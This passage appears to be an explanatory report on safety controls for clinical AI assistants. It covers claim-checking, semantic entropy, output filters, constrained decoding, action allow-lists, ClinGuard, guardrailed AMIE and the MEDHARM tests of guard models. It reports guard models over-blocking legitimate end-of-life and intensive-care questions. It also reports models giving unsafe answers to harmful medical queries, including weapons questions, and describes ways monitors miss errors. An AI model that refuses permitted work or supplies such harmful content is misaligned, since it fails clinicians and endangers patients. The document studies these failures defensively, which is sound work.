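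To test the system, Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public set of anonymised hospital records. For each patient, they used the doctor's original summary of the stay and one written by a language model. The summaries gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total. The majority label became the reference answer, and other clinicians settled the 478 cases in which all three disagreed.

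VeriFact matched the reference for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims in the model-written summaries. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician at the task.

That comparison favours the software because VeriFact is scored on its agreement with a consensus, while each clinician is scored on agreement with another individual who also makes mistakes. In a simplified case with two labels and independent mistakes, two clinicians who are each right 94% of the time agree on only about 89% of statements (0.94² + 0.06²), and two who are each right 92% of the time agree on about 85%. By this rough calculation, VeriFact is about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on atomic claims.

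Overall agreement is also a weak measure of how well a filter finds errors, because most statements are correct. If VeriFact's labels for the 77-year-old man are right, a program that marked every claim as Supported would score 90% on his summary and miss all the errors. The clinicians often disagreed about which statements were errors. Where at least one of the three chose Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31–34% of the time. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%, so all three seldom agreed that a statement was unsupported. A hospital choosing a filter like this should ask what share of the wrong statements it catches and how many correct ones it flags.

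VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries. Even with the two negative labels combined, it matched the reference for only about 79% of statements. Doctors had often included things they knew from seeing the patient or from notes missing from the database. A clinician who adds such details to a model's draft could cause more false alarms.

The percentages are precise because the dataset is large, but they describe only 100 patients. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) state in the data release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, that the records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, with clinical notes only from intensive care. The release matches the journal version of the study and has a slightly lower final count of 13,070 statements.

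Any filter that relies on the chart in this way shares two of VeriFact's limits. It checks only what the text contains, so a summary that omits a lung nodule can pass with every claim supported. It also treats the record as true, so if a note lists a father's psychiatric illness as the patient's own, a later summary that repeats the error will appear well supported.

The order to give vancomycin every 8 hours is an instruction, and Chung and colleagues classify instructions as statements with no truth value to check. VeriFact could catch a draft that gave the man's clearance as 100 ml/min, but a filter needs medical knowledge as well as the chart to catch the wrong dosing interval.

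*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. Its system identifies the medical terms in a claim and has a language model write a database query that joins the patient's record tables to a medical knowledge base. For the claim "patient was given a vasodilator", the query finds nitroprusside in the medication table, matches it to the knowledge base's entry listing it as a vasodilator, and returns "true". A hospital could in principle join the creatinine result to its vancomycin dosing table in the same way. The check would depend on an up-to-date table, a recent result and a correctly written query.

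### Comparing several answers to the same question

When no reference source is available, a filter can test whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method for this. The software samples several answers to one prompt and a model groups those that mean the same thing, so "q8h" and "three times a day" would normally fall into one group. The software then calculates

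H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all the groups. H is the semantic entropy. It is zero when all the answers have the same meaning and rises as they spread over more groups.

Suppose ten drafts for the vancomycin patient split seven, two and one: seven give a 24-hour interval, two give 12 hours and one gives 8 hours. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

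Ten drafts with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If the vendor had set the threshold at 0.5, the software would flag this case for review.

Now suppose all ten drafts give 8 hours. They form one group, so p is 1, H is 0 and the wrong order passes. This could easily happen if the record summary had left out the creatinine result. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

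The number of samples also limits what this check can catch. If the model writes the 8-hour order in 5% of drafts, ten new samples will contain no such draft about 60% of the time. The entropy could then be zero even though the draft on the doctor's screen is the rare wrong one. A careful vendor would also check that the draft belongs to the largest group of samples. The samples also need some randomness, because ten runs that always take the most probable token would give an entropy of zero for any question.

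A measure that needs less computation uses the probabilities of individual tokens from a single answer. Hakim and colleagues tried this on their drug-safety narratives and found that the ones experts judged inaccurate had lower average uncertainty than the accurate ones. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), a review, reports that semantic entropy did better than token-level measures at finding errors in general question answering, and calls it "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". That seems too optimistic for drug doses, because the errors most likely to pass are the ones the model makes every time.

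### What happens after a filter fires

The vendor or hospital also has to decide what the software does with a suspect answer. The delay in the table is in addition to the time the check takes.

| Action | Result for the vancomycin draft | Further delay |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A fixed message replaces the draft | Almost none, but the doctor must write the order |
| Flag | The doctor sees the draft with a warning | The time needed to read and resolve the warning |
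| Redact | Software deletes the suspect words | Almost none |
| Regenerate | The model writes a new draft, and the filter checks it | At least one more generation and check |

Redaction works when the remaining text is still useful. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes software that removes identifiers such as medical record numbers and postcodes. Redaction is a poor remedy for dosing errors, because an order with its dose or interval deleted is incomplete. Flagging leaves the decision to a clinician, so its value depends on how carefully the clinician reads.

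Regeneration suits faults that software can describe precisely. Guardrails AI, a software package that Dong and colleagues review, checks an answer against a specification and can write a corrective prompt when the answer fails. Hyperscribe's retries for badly formatted notes work similarly. A prompt such as "the interval is too short for a clearance of 35" gives the model a specific error to correct, but the filter can write that prompt only if it has already found the error.

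In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) measured how the handling of flagged answers affects how often rule-breaking answers reach users. Their filter applies fixed rules on format, completeness, the limits of the model's authority, its use of outside tools and the consistency of its answers. It can allow an answer, have the model repair it, block it or pass it to a clinician. They tested five models on two sets of 200 clinical scenarios. When a clinician was available to take over withheld cases, users received a rule-breaking answer in at most 6% of scenarios for every model. With no clinician, the share ranged from 0% to 50%.

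Repair explained much of the difference. It succeeded in 75–96% of attempts for three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Qwen 7B, a small open model, it succeeded in less than 10%, because that model's output was often too malformed to repair. With a clinician available, Qwen's results looked safe, but the filter withheld more than half of its answers, and clinicians would have had to deal with all of those cases.

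A larger test used 2,935 scenarios based on 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Without the filter, 24.9% of answers from Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule. With the filter and a clinician handoff, no answer that reached the user broke a rule. An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of these cases without knowing the filter's decisions. Of the 30 answers the filter had allowed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result and an inappropriate drug.

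The estimate is rough because it rests on one reviewer and 30 answers, and its 95% range is 7% to 34%. Even 7% is well above the zero from the rule checks. The physician judged none of the 20 withheld cases harmful, but all of them lacked critical information because the replacement message only told the user to consult a clinician. A patient at home with an urgent symptom may lose time as a result, though a doctor can usually work around the missing information.

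### Delay, and text already on the screen

The checks take very different amounts of time. A pattern search is almost immediate, while a guard model adds one model run. VeriFact runs a search and makes a judgment for each claim, so the 30 claims about the man with the bile-duct infection needed 30 judgments. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires generating ten extra answers and comparing them. A vendor can run many of these steps in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

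Ghafoor and colleagues report that each answer that passed their loop took an average of 8.5 seconds on four high-end processors. They also report a throughput of about 150 queries an hour, or one every 24 seconds, so the wait in a busy service could be longer. They recommend keeping the full loop for higher-risk questions and using lighter checks elsewhere.

Many chat products stream text, showing each word as the model produces it, which makes delay more noticeable. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds to write (illustrative figures), but the reader sees the first words almost at once. If a filter needs the finished answer, the vendor has to hold back all the text for those six seconds plus the time the check takes.

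The vendor could instead check the text in pieces. With pieces of 50 tokens, the reader waits about a second plus one check before the first words appear. But a piece may end at "vancomycin 1,000 mg every", before the number that makes the order dangerous, or at a dose that the next sentence tells the reader not to use. A longer overlap between pieces helps with the split order, but no filter can judge a qualification that the model hasn't written yet.

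Another option is to stream the answer as the model writes it, check it at the end and withdraw it if it fails. By then the patient may have read it, copied it or acted on it, so the check works more like monitoring than enforcement. Woebot's software held back every reply until the checks had finished, which is easier with short messages. A visit note can also wait, since the doctor usually reads it after the model has finished. For the vancomycin order, even a 24-second pause would matter little because the doses should be 24 hours apart, so the hospital has good reason to withhold the whole draft until the check is complete.

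## How are rules enforced while the model is writing or acting?

In runtime enforcement, software outside the model removes a forbidden word from the model's choices or refuses to carry out an action the model has proposed. This happens earlier than filtering, which needs at least a piece of text to check. The rule holds regardless of the model's weights. But it covers only what its author specified, so a patient can still get the wrong dose even when the rule is enforced perfectly.

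### Removing tokens from the choice

Constrained decoding changes the step in which the software picks the next token. Before each pick, the software compares the text so far with a rule and works out A, the set of tokens that the rule allows next. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), for each token i in A, summing over every token j in A.

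In a new version of the invented vancomycin draft, the model gives the interval "8" a probability of 0.55, "12" 0.25 and "24" 0.20. The hospital forbids intervals shorter than 12 hours. Removing "8" leaves a total probability of 0.45, so "12" rises to 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and "24" to 0.20/0.45 = 0.44. The draft can no longer contain "every 8 hours". But the man with a clearance of 35 ml/min needs a dose every 24 hours, and the most likely draft still prescribes one every 12 hours.

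A stricter rule could read the clearance from the chart and allow only "24" at that level. The draft would then always give the right interval, provided the clearance in the chart was correct. The interval would in effect come from the hospital's dosing table, and the model would write only the surrounding text.

Like a pattern filter, a ban on only "8" would miss other wordings of the same order. Constraining the whole format is safer, for example with an order form whose interval field accepts only 12, 24 or 48. Listing the few allowed values is much easier than listing every forbidden phrase.

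The rescaling happens one token at a time, so a rule about dosing intervals can also change which dose the patient is likely to get. Suppose the rule requires a 24-hour interval, and the model begins an order with "1,000 mg" in 90% of drafts and with "750 mg" in 10%. After "1,000 mg" it writes an 8-hour interval 95% of the time and a 24-hour interval 5% of the time, and after "750 mg" it always writes 24 hours. Without the constraint, 750 mg is more than twice as common as 1,000 mg among the drafts that obey the rule (10% of all drafts, against 4.5%). But the constraint takes effect only after the model has written the amount, so 90% of drafts now read "1,000 mg every 24 hours".

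A vendor can add constraints like these itself if it runs an open-weight model, but with a closed model it depends on what the developer's service offers. In either case, the method is most useful for controlling the form of the output. It can force a note to include a creatinine field, but a model with no creatinine result in its input may fill that field with an invented one.

### Letting ordinary code do the arithmetic

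When a formula or table determines a number, the vendor can have ordinary code calculate it instead of the model. The code gives the same result every time for the same inputs, and a pharmacist can check it line by line.

In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained three small models to read a case description, pick a calculator, extract the inputs and write a short script, which a separate program then runs. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points.

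The model still chooses the formula and the inputs, and it can get either wrong. If it used the vancomycin patient's weight in pounds (154) instead of kilograms (70), the code would calculate a clearance of 77 ml/min, more than twice the true figure.

The formula may also be out of date. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, tried a similar design on a test of 1,100 cases that call for 55 clinical calculators. They first compared the test's formulas with current guidelines and flagged 16 of the 55 over concerns about their version, use or coefficients. Researchers use this test to score medical systems, so a system could earn full marks on some cases by applying a formula that a specialist would question.

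TDM-AID, a Malaysian system for vancomycin, divides the work in the same way. Fixed code does the calculations, and OpenAI's general model GPT-4o interprets the results and drafts the advice using retrieved guideline text. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, researchers ran it on the records of 30 past adult patients at Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah, so it did not affect their treatment. Two pharmacists scored the output against the original pharmacists' consultations.

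The calculations were right in every case. The parts that relied on the language model did less well, with median scores of 83% for clinical judgement and 58% for predictions. The system scored 0% on timing the next blood sample because it never gave a time. In five of the 30 cases (17%), it recommended a dose above a preset safety threshold. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%, but even 7% is too high for a drug that can damage the kidneys.

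Correct arithmetic did not ensure safe advice, because the model still wrote the recommendation. A hard limit on the final dose would have stopped those five drafts. The errors included doses above 4 g a day, and a hospital might well set its limit at 4 g. The 8-hour order in the example totals 3 g a day, so it would be allowed.

### Lists of permitted actions

A language model cannot place an order by itself. It writes a request in a set format, and other software carries it out. The vendor can give that software a list of permitted actions and have it refuse everything else. Hyperscribe, for instance, limits its model to a set of chart commands. If an assistant's list includes "draft an order" but not "sign an order", the model can draft an order for vancomycin, but the software will refuse any request from the model to sign it.

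The weakness is that a list covers kinds of action. Drafting an order is permitted, so drafting a bad one is too. The Clinical Harness, a design published in June 2026, tries to deal with this by attaching conditions to each entry. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, call each entry a "skill", meaning one clinical task together with the conditions for its use. A card for each skill records its intended patients, inputs, outputs, units, version, evidence, known failures and the human review it needs. The system has four layers:

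- The safety layer checks that the inputs are complete, in range and from a known source. It blocks requests outside a skill's stated use and requires a clinician to confirm high-risk decisions.
- The registry stores the cards and acts as the permitted-action list. A skill without a card cannot run, and neither can a registered skill outside its stated use.
- The orchestration layer fixes which skill may follow which. If two skills disagree or one fails to respond, it sends the case down a preset route, often to a clinician.
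- The audit layer records users, inputs, versions, outputs and clinicians' actions. Repeated overrides or safety events can lead to the restriction or suspension of a skill.

Xu and colleagues use osteoporosis as an example. One skill estimates bone loss from a routine CT scan, and the safety layer can block that skill if the scan's settings fall outside the range in which developers validated it. A low-risk patient may get educational material. For a high-risk patient, three other skills run in parallel and pass their results to a fifth, which proposes treatment. A clinician then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal.

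This design's attention to units and definitions is good because two accurate tools can together produce a dangerous result, for example if one reports kidney function adjusted for body size and the next requires the unadjusted figure. But the Clinical Harness is untested. Xu and colleagues describe the nine osteoporosis skills as a specification rather than working, validated modules, and they offer a plan for validation but no results from patients or simulated cases. The plan begins with testing each skill, then running the system silently alongside normal care.

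### Checking a proposed action before it runs

Even an action on the list may break a rule in a particular case, so some systems check each proposal against fixed rules before anything happens. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a simple form in which one component matches the clinical terms in the model's answer to predefined treatment pathways, and another applies safety rules before the clinician sees the recommendation. The matching works only for terms the software recognises.

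ClinGuard, published in October 2026, is much more elaborate. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, designed it for coordinating care, for example moving a patient from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. A language model drafts a proposal, such as a referral packet, but has no permission to send it. ClinGuard takes a time-stamped copy of the relevant data and puts the proposal through five checks, stopping at the first failure:

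1. The system has permission to do this for this patient, and the action respects privacy rules.
2. Every claim in the proposal points to a source.
3. The proposal meets the prerequisites of the care pathway and breaks no prohibition.
4. The proposal is complete and consistent.
5. A named person is responsible for the action, and anyone who must sign it has done so.

ClinGuard then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, or vetoes it and passes it to a person. The same data and the same version of the rules always give the same verdict. The hospital has to define any vague term in a rule. For instance, it might define "hemodynamic instability" as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. If the software has to interpret free text and its confidence is low, it may not approve the action.

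Three modules work alongside these checks. A pathway engine turns approved proposals into tasks in the health record. A ledger records each decision with the data and rule versions used to make it. An outcomes monitor tracks delays, vetoes and differences between patient groups, and can restrict what the system may do. At level 0 the system only drafts, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 the system can complete certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. High-risk clinical orders stay as drafts until a clinician signs them, so even at level 2 ClinGuard could not send the vancomycin order by itself.

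Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on 200 proposals for synthetic patients and 100 based on past hospital records. They introduced five faults into each proposal, one at a time: a missing prerequisite, an invented policy, a step taken too early, out-of-date patient data, and a half-finished task reported as complete. A fault counted as intercepted only if the right check fired on the faulty version and not on the original. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic cases and 87.4% in those based on hospital records. Nobody has yet tested it in live care.

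In the synthetic cases, it intercepted 99–100% of four kinds of fault but only 56.5% of the missing prerequisites. The low figure was due more to the data than to the check. Every original proposal already lacked a required admission form, so the check often fired on both the original and the modified version.

The high figures should also be discounted somewhat, because Wu and colleagues derived the five faults from the rules that ClinGuard enforces. They acknowledge that the results don't measure how well it detects naturally occurring errors. More seriously, ClinGuard did not approve a single proposal in the tests, partly because the records lacked required forms, insurance details and contacts, so there is no evidence so far that it would let sound work through at a useful rate. Three of the researchers have also applied for a patent on the methods. The team plans a randomised trial at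 Duke Health in which hospital units start using the system at different times.

Speed should not be an obstacle. ClinGuard's own steps took about a tenth of a second out of a total of around 25 seconds, most of which was spent waiting for the language model.

### Holding advice until a physician approves it

Another way to enforce a rule is to withhold a whole class of output until a person releases it. Google researchers tried this with AMIE, a system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their version, guardrailed AMIE. It takes the patient's history but must not give individual advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient.

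The system has two barriers, and the second is much stronger. During the conversation, a guard agent, also a prompted language model, screens each reply for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, with at most three attempts per turn. After the conversation, the system writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient that contains the diagnosis and plan. A physician reads them beside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. Ordinary software controls sending, so the message is sent only if the physician releases it. Advice can still reach the patient during the conversation if the guard agent fails to recognise it.

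Vedadi and colleagues tested this design on simulated cases. Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes and messages without knowing their source, and 19 others rated the results.

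| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Messages that the reviewing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis, as scored by software | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Fabricated or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |

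With 60 scenarios, AMIE's true abstention rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. One evaluator judged each conversation, and none of AMIE's six lapses was a definite case of advice. It is hard to decide what counts as advice. In one borderline example, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80% of them. So 90% is a decent result for the guard agent, but a hospital that has promised regulators "no individual advice" would need to know what happened in the other 10% of conversations.

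The comparison with clinicians favours the software because the clinicians had no training in this unusual task. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of the clinicians' ability in practice. Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the physicians' edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of AMIE's scenarios, including the 21.7% of all scenarios in which they made it worse.

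AMIE has since been used with real patients under a looser rule. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who talked to it before an urgent care visit at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. This version told patients about possible diagnoses and presented them as topics to raise at the visit. A physician watched each chat live over a shared screen and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused marked distress, if there was potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

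The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had already excluded people who needed emergency care or had mental-health complaints. The supervisor also spoke to each patient afterwards to correct any errors, so the study doesn't show how safe AMIE would be on its own.

### Why omissions are harder to prevent

The supervisor's power to stop a chat is also the basic power of most enforcement software: it watches what happens and halts the program before a forbidden step. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out the limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He showed that a monitor that can only watch and halt can enforce a policy only if the policy meets these conditions:

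- The monitor can judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Let σ be a run and σ[1..i] its first i steps. If σ breaks the policy, there must be some i such that every possible continuation of σ[1..i] also breaks it. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, but the term has no special connection to patient safety. The conditions are necessary for enforcement but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to detect the relevant step and prevent it.

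The rule "Never send an 8-hour vancomycin order for a patient with a clearance of 35" meets the conditions because the software can stop the order just before it is sent. The rule "Someone must eventually measure the vancomycin level in his blood" doesn't meet them, because the test could always still happen later, so there is never a step at which the monitor can detect a violation.

A deadline helps only partly. If the rule is "measure the level within 48 hours", the software can detect at hour 48 that nobody has done it, but halting the program won't get the level measured. The software must also be able to act, such as by alerting a nurse or ordering the test, and the outcome then depends on what the nurse does. ClinGuard, for example, is designed to track each task until someone completes it and to pass overdue tasks to a person.

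A rule against omitting something is often better written as a rule against acting without it. The hospital could forbid the system from submitting a vancomycin order that does not include a time for the next blood sample. The software controls submission, so it can enforce this rule. The rule would have blocked every TDM-AID draft that lacked a sampling time. ClinGuard's check for missing forms works on the same principle.

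Catching omissions this way requires someone to know in advance what should be there, and a later action to hold back. Both are harder to arrange in a conversation. Each scenario in the guardrailed AMIE study came with ten "red flag" symptoms that an examiner considered important to ask about. AMIE covered 64.2% of them, more than either group of clinicians (40.0% and 51.7%). Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a good clinician wouldn't be expected to ask about all ten. The guard agent could check every reply for inappropriate advice, but it had no list of the questions AMIE should ask. In one case, the final note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder.

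Schneider's first condition also rules out policies that concern many runs together, such as "The system must serve Spanish-speaking patients as well as English-speaking ones", because no single referral can break them. ClinGuard's outcomes monitor therefore treats a growing gap between patient groups differently from an overdue task or a failed delivery. The gap can only reduce the system's autonomy afterwards, while the other two can stop an action already under way.

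Halting can also cause an omission. If the software blocks the 8-hour order and nobody notices, the man in the example gets no antibiotic for his serious infection. A safe design has to block the order and make sure a particular person quickly learns it was blocked.

### Gaps in the rules and errors in the data

Like pattern filters, all these rules depend on someone foreseeing the problem. Adding rules closes gaps, but each new rule needs upkeep. Wu and colleagues say that every pathway, threshold and rule needs an owner, a review cycle and a decision about when to retire it. ClinGuard can record this work, but the hospital has to pay people to do it.

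Unlike training, enforcing a hospital's own rules while the model is writing or acting shifts responsibility to the hospital. When a bad dose passes because the hospital's table has a gap, the hospital can find the table's owner and fix the gap the same day, without waiting for the developer or vendor. It is also harder for the hospital to blame the model.

Rules can also be too rigid for events such as a patient leaving against medical advice or a nursing facility withdrawing a place it had offered. ClinGuard sensibly sends cases like these to a person, but a badly specified pathway could send so many that staff stop reading the alerts carefully. ClinGuard also refuses every action when it can't verify its rules or write to its ledger. This prevents unchecked actions during a fault, but the hospital then needs a manual procedure for when the system is down.

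There is a similar choice about how to handle missing data. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a prescription checker that reports an "information gap" when it lacks patient data, instead of guessing whether the prescription is safe. For the vancomycin patient, "no recent creatinine result" would be a much more useful answer than an approval. But in ClinGuard's tests, strict checking let nothing through when records had many gaps.

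Wrong data is more dangerous than missing data because the software has no obvious reason to stop. Suppose the man's creatinine was 1.0 mg/dl last month and is 2.0 today, but the system reads the old result. The formula gives a clearance of 70 ml/min instead of 35, and every rule that depends on the clearance treats his kidneys as working twice as well as they do. ClinGuard's time-stamped copy would help an investigator find the mistake later, since it preserves the data the system had at the time. A rule that rejects old results would catch the error beforehand, but it would not catch a new result that the laboratory had filed under the wrong patient's name.

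## Which approach controls which risk?

Few studies test more than one kind of control on the same questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, published in June 2026, does so with a new test called MEDHARM, which sends dangerous medical queries to general models, medical fine-tunes and models with a guard model in front of them. The results are good evidence on how training and filtering deal with dangerous requests, but almost none on ordinary clinical mistakes such as the 8-hour vancomycin order.

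### Dangerous requests and the model's own training

MEDHARM has 1,100 queries, 110 in each of ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose, and chemical or biological weapons. Language models drafted candidates, and people with a medical background removed the implausible or low-risk ones and rewrote the rest to resemble real questions. About 40% of the queries have a professional cover story, such as work on a toxicology report. The team rated 82% of them as high or critical risk.

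A GPT-5 model scored the answers of 15 models. It counted an answer as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even hedged, and it separately counted answers with concrete steps that someone could follow. A third score, safe helpfulness, gives credit for withholding the dangerous detail while still offering useful clinical guidance. These are eight of the 15 models:

| Model | Type | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful steps | Safe helpfulness (0–100) |
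|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General, open-weight | 1.6% | 1.5% | 96.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical fine-tune | 4.8% | 4.0% | 95.3 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Medical fine-tune | 23.9% | 19.4% | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical fine-tune | 61.2% | 47.5% | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | General, closed | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General, closed | 4.1% | 3.0% | 95.5 |
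| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General, used through its developer's service | 7.8% | 5.6% | 92.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | General, closed | 8.7% | 6.5% | 91.8 |

On a sample of 200 queries, the scoring model agreed with human annotators about unsafe content 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1.6% from one of 61.2%, but a gap of one or two percentage points is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

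The UltraMedical model and the 4.8% model were both fine-tuned from the same general Llama model, so medical fine-tuning can remove most of a model's safety training or leave nearly all of it in place. The choice of training data probably explains much of the difference. Aloe-Beta's developers started from a raw version of Llama that had no safety training and gave unsafe answers to 59.7% of the queries. After they fine-tuned it on data that included safety-focused medical examples, the rate fell to 23.9%.

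A single safety test isn't enough for a vendor to rely on, though. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot simulation, the UltraMedical models complied with harmful instructions less often than their general counterparts, but on MEDHARM, an UltraMedical model did far worse than its counterpart. The robot test used commands and MEDHARM mostly uses questions in clinical language, so a model may have learned to refuse harmful requests in one form but not the other.

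Unsafe answers can also be concentrated in one category, which an average doesn't show. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the queries about chemical and biological weapons. Those 83 answers were most of its roughly 96 unsafe answers across the whole test. Of the general Llama model's 18 or so unsafe answers, 13 were in the category that covers anaesthesia for illegal organ removal. A hospital comparing models should therefore ask for results by category.

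Newer versions aren't always safer. GPT-5.5 gave about 45 unsafe answers, compared with about two for GPT-5.3. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found a similar decline in a milder safeguard, the disclaimer that a chatbot is not a doctor. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. A hospital that wants a warning on every answer would do better to have ordinary software add one than to rely on the model.

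### What a guard model adds to a trained model

The MEDHARM team then put guard models in front of some of these models. Each guard received only the user's question. If the guard classified the question as unsafe, the user got a standard refusal. Otherwise, the question went to the main model.

Llama Guard, in a small version with 1 billion parameters, detected 98.6% of the harmful queries (1,085 of 1,100). It also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 benign medical questions. OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 0.2% of the benign questions but missed more than half of the harmful ones, detecting 46.0%. (The team also tested Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, but their published detection percentages don't match the published counts.)

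The next table gives the share of unsafe answers that reached the user. The "expected" column is each model's rate without a guard multiplied by 54%, the share of harmful queries that OpenAI's moderation model let through. This would be the rate if the guard and the main model failed independently.

| Main model | No guard | OpenAI moderation, expected | OpenAI moderation, measured | Llama Guard, measured |
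|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's moderation model blocked almost half of the harmful queries but made no measurable difference to Llama's answers, because Llama would have refused most of those queries anyway. The same filter removed nearly half of the unsafe answers from OpenBioLLM, a medical model that refuses far less. The Llama result is based on only about 18 unsafe answers, but the Qwen result, based on more than 200, is similar. A vendor therefore can't estimate the safety of two layers by multiplying their separate failure rates, because both layers may catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones.

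Llama Guard cut Llama's unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell from 96.2 to 1.3. The score fell because queries that Llama Guard flagged got a standard refusal, which contains no clinical guidance and so scores about zero. Llama itself answered only the 1.4% of queries that Llama Guard missed (96.2 × 1.4% ≈ 1.3). The score covers only harmful queries, so it does not measure how Llama Guard affects answers to ordinary questions.

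Losing Llama's own refusal still matters for patients, because someone who asks about a lethal dose may be in immediate danger, and that refusal would usually have pointed them towards help. The vendor could easily restore some of that help by replacing the standard refusal with a helpline or poison-centre number, much as Woebot's app offered helplines. The MEDHARM team tested only the standard refusal.

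### False alarms when harmful queries are rare

MEDHARM has slightly more harmful queries than benign ones. In a hospital, harmful queries are presumably very rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Let h be the share of queries that are harmful, d the guard's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h)).

Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 10,000 queries and 10 of them are harmful (an invented figure).

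| | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries stopped, out of 10 | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| Legitimate queries stopped, out of 9,990 | 739 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.3% | 19% |

Llama Guard stops about 10 harmful queries and 739 legitimate ones, so roughly 75 of every 76 alarms are false. Most of its alarms would be correct only if more than 7% of all queries were harmful. For OpenAI's moderation model, the threshold is about 0.4%.

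The false-alarm rates are uncertain. An appendix to the MEDHARM paper gives 6.4% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for OpenAI's moderation model, which would reduce the false alarms to about 639 and 10. The test was also easy, because the benign questions came from a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, which differ from the harmful queries in topic and style. A guard could therefore tell the two sets apart without judging the danger. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which each unsafe request is paired with a harmless one about the same medical condition and of almost the same length.

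Real clinical questions can closely resemble dangerous ones. Llama Guard wrongly blocked a question about relieving breathing distress at the end of life and another about preventing sedatives from suppressing an intensive-care patient's breathing. Its false alarms would probably affect palliative care, intensive care and toxicology most, because staff there ask about dangerous doses to avoid them.

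If clinicians have to review the alarms, this will take up their time. *CG-Probes* (2026), by the developers of a filter for urgent queries at a Czech cancer hospital, identifies this risk. At an assumed two minutes per alarm, reviewing Llama Guard's 749 alarms would take about 25 hours of staff time, and reviewing the 25 or so from OpenAI's moderation model would take less than an hour.

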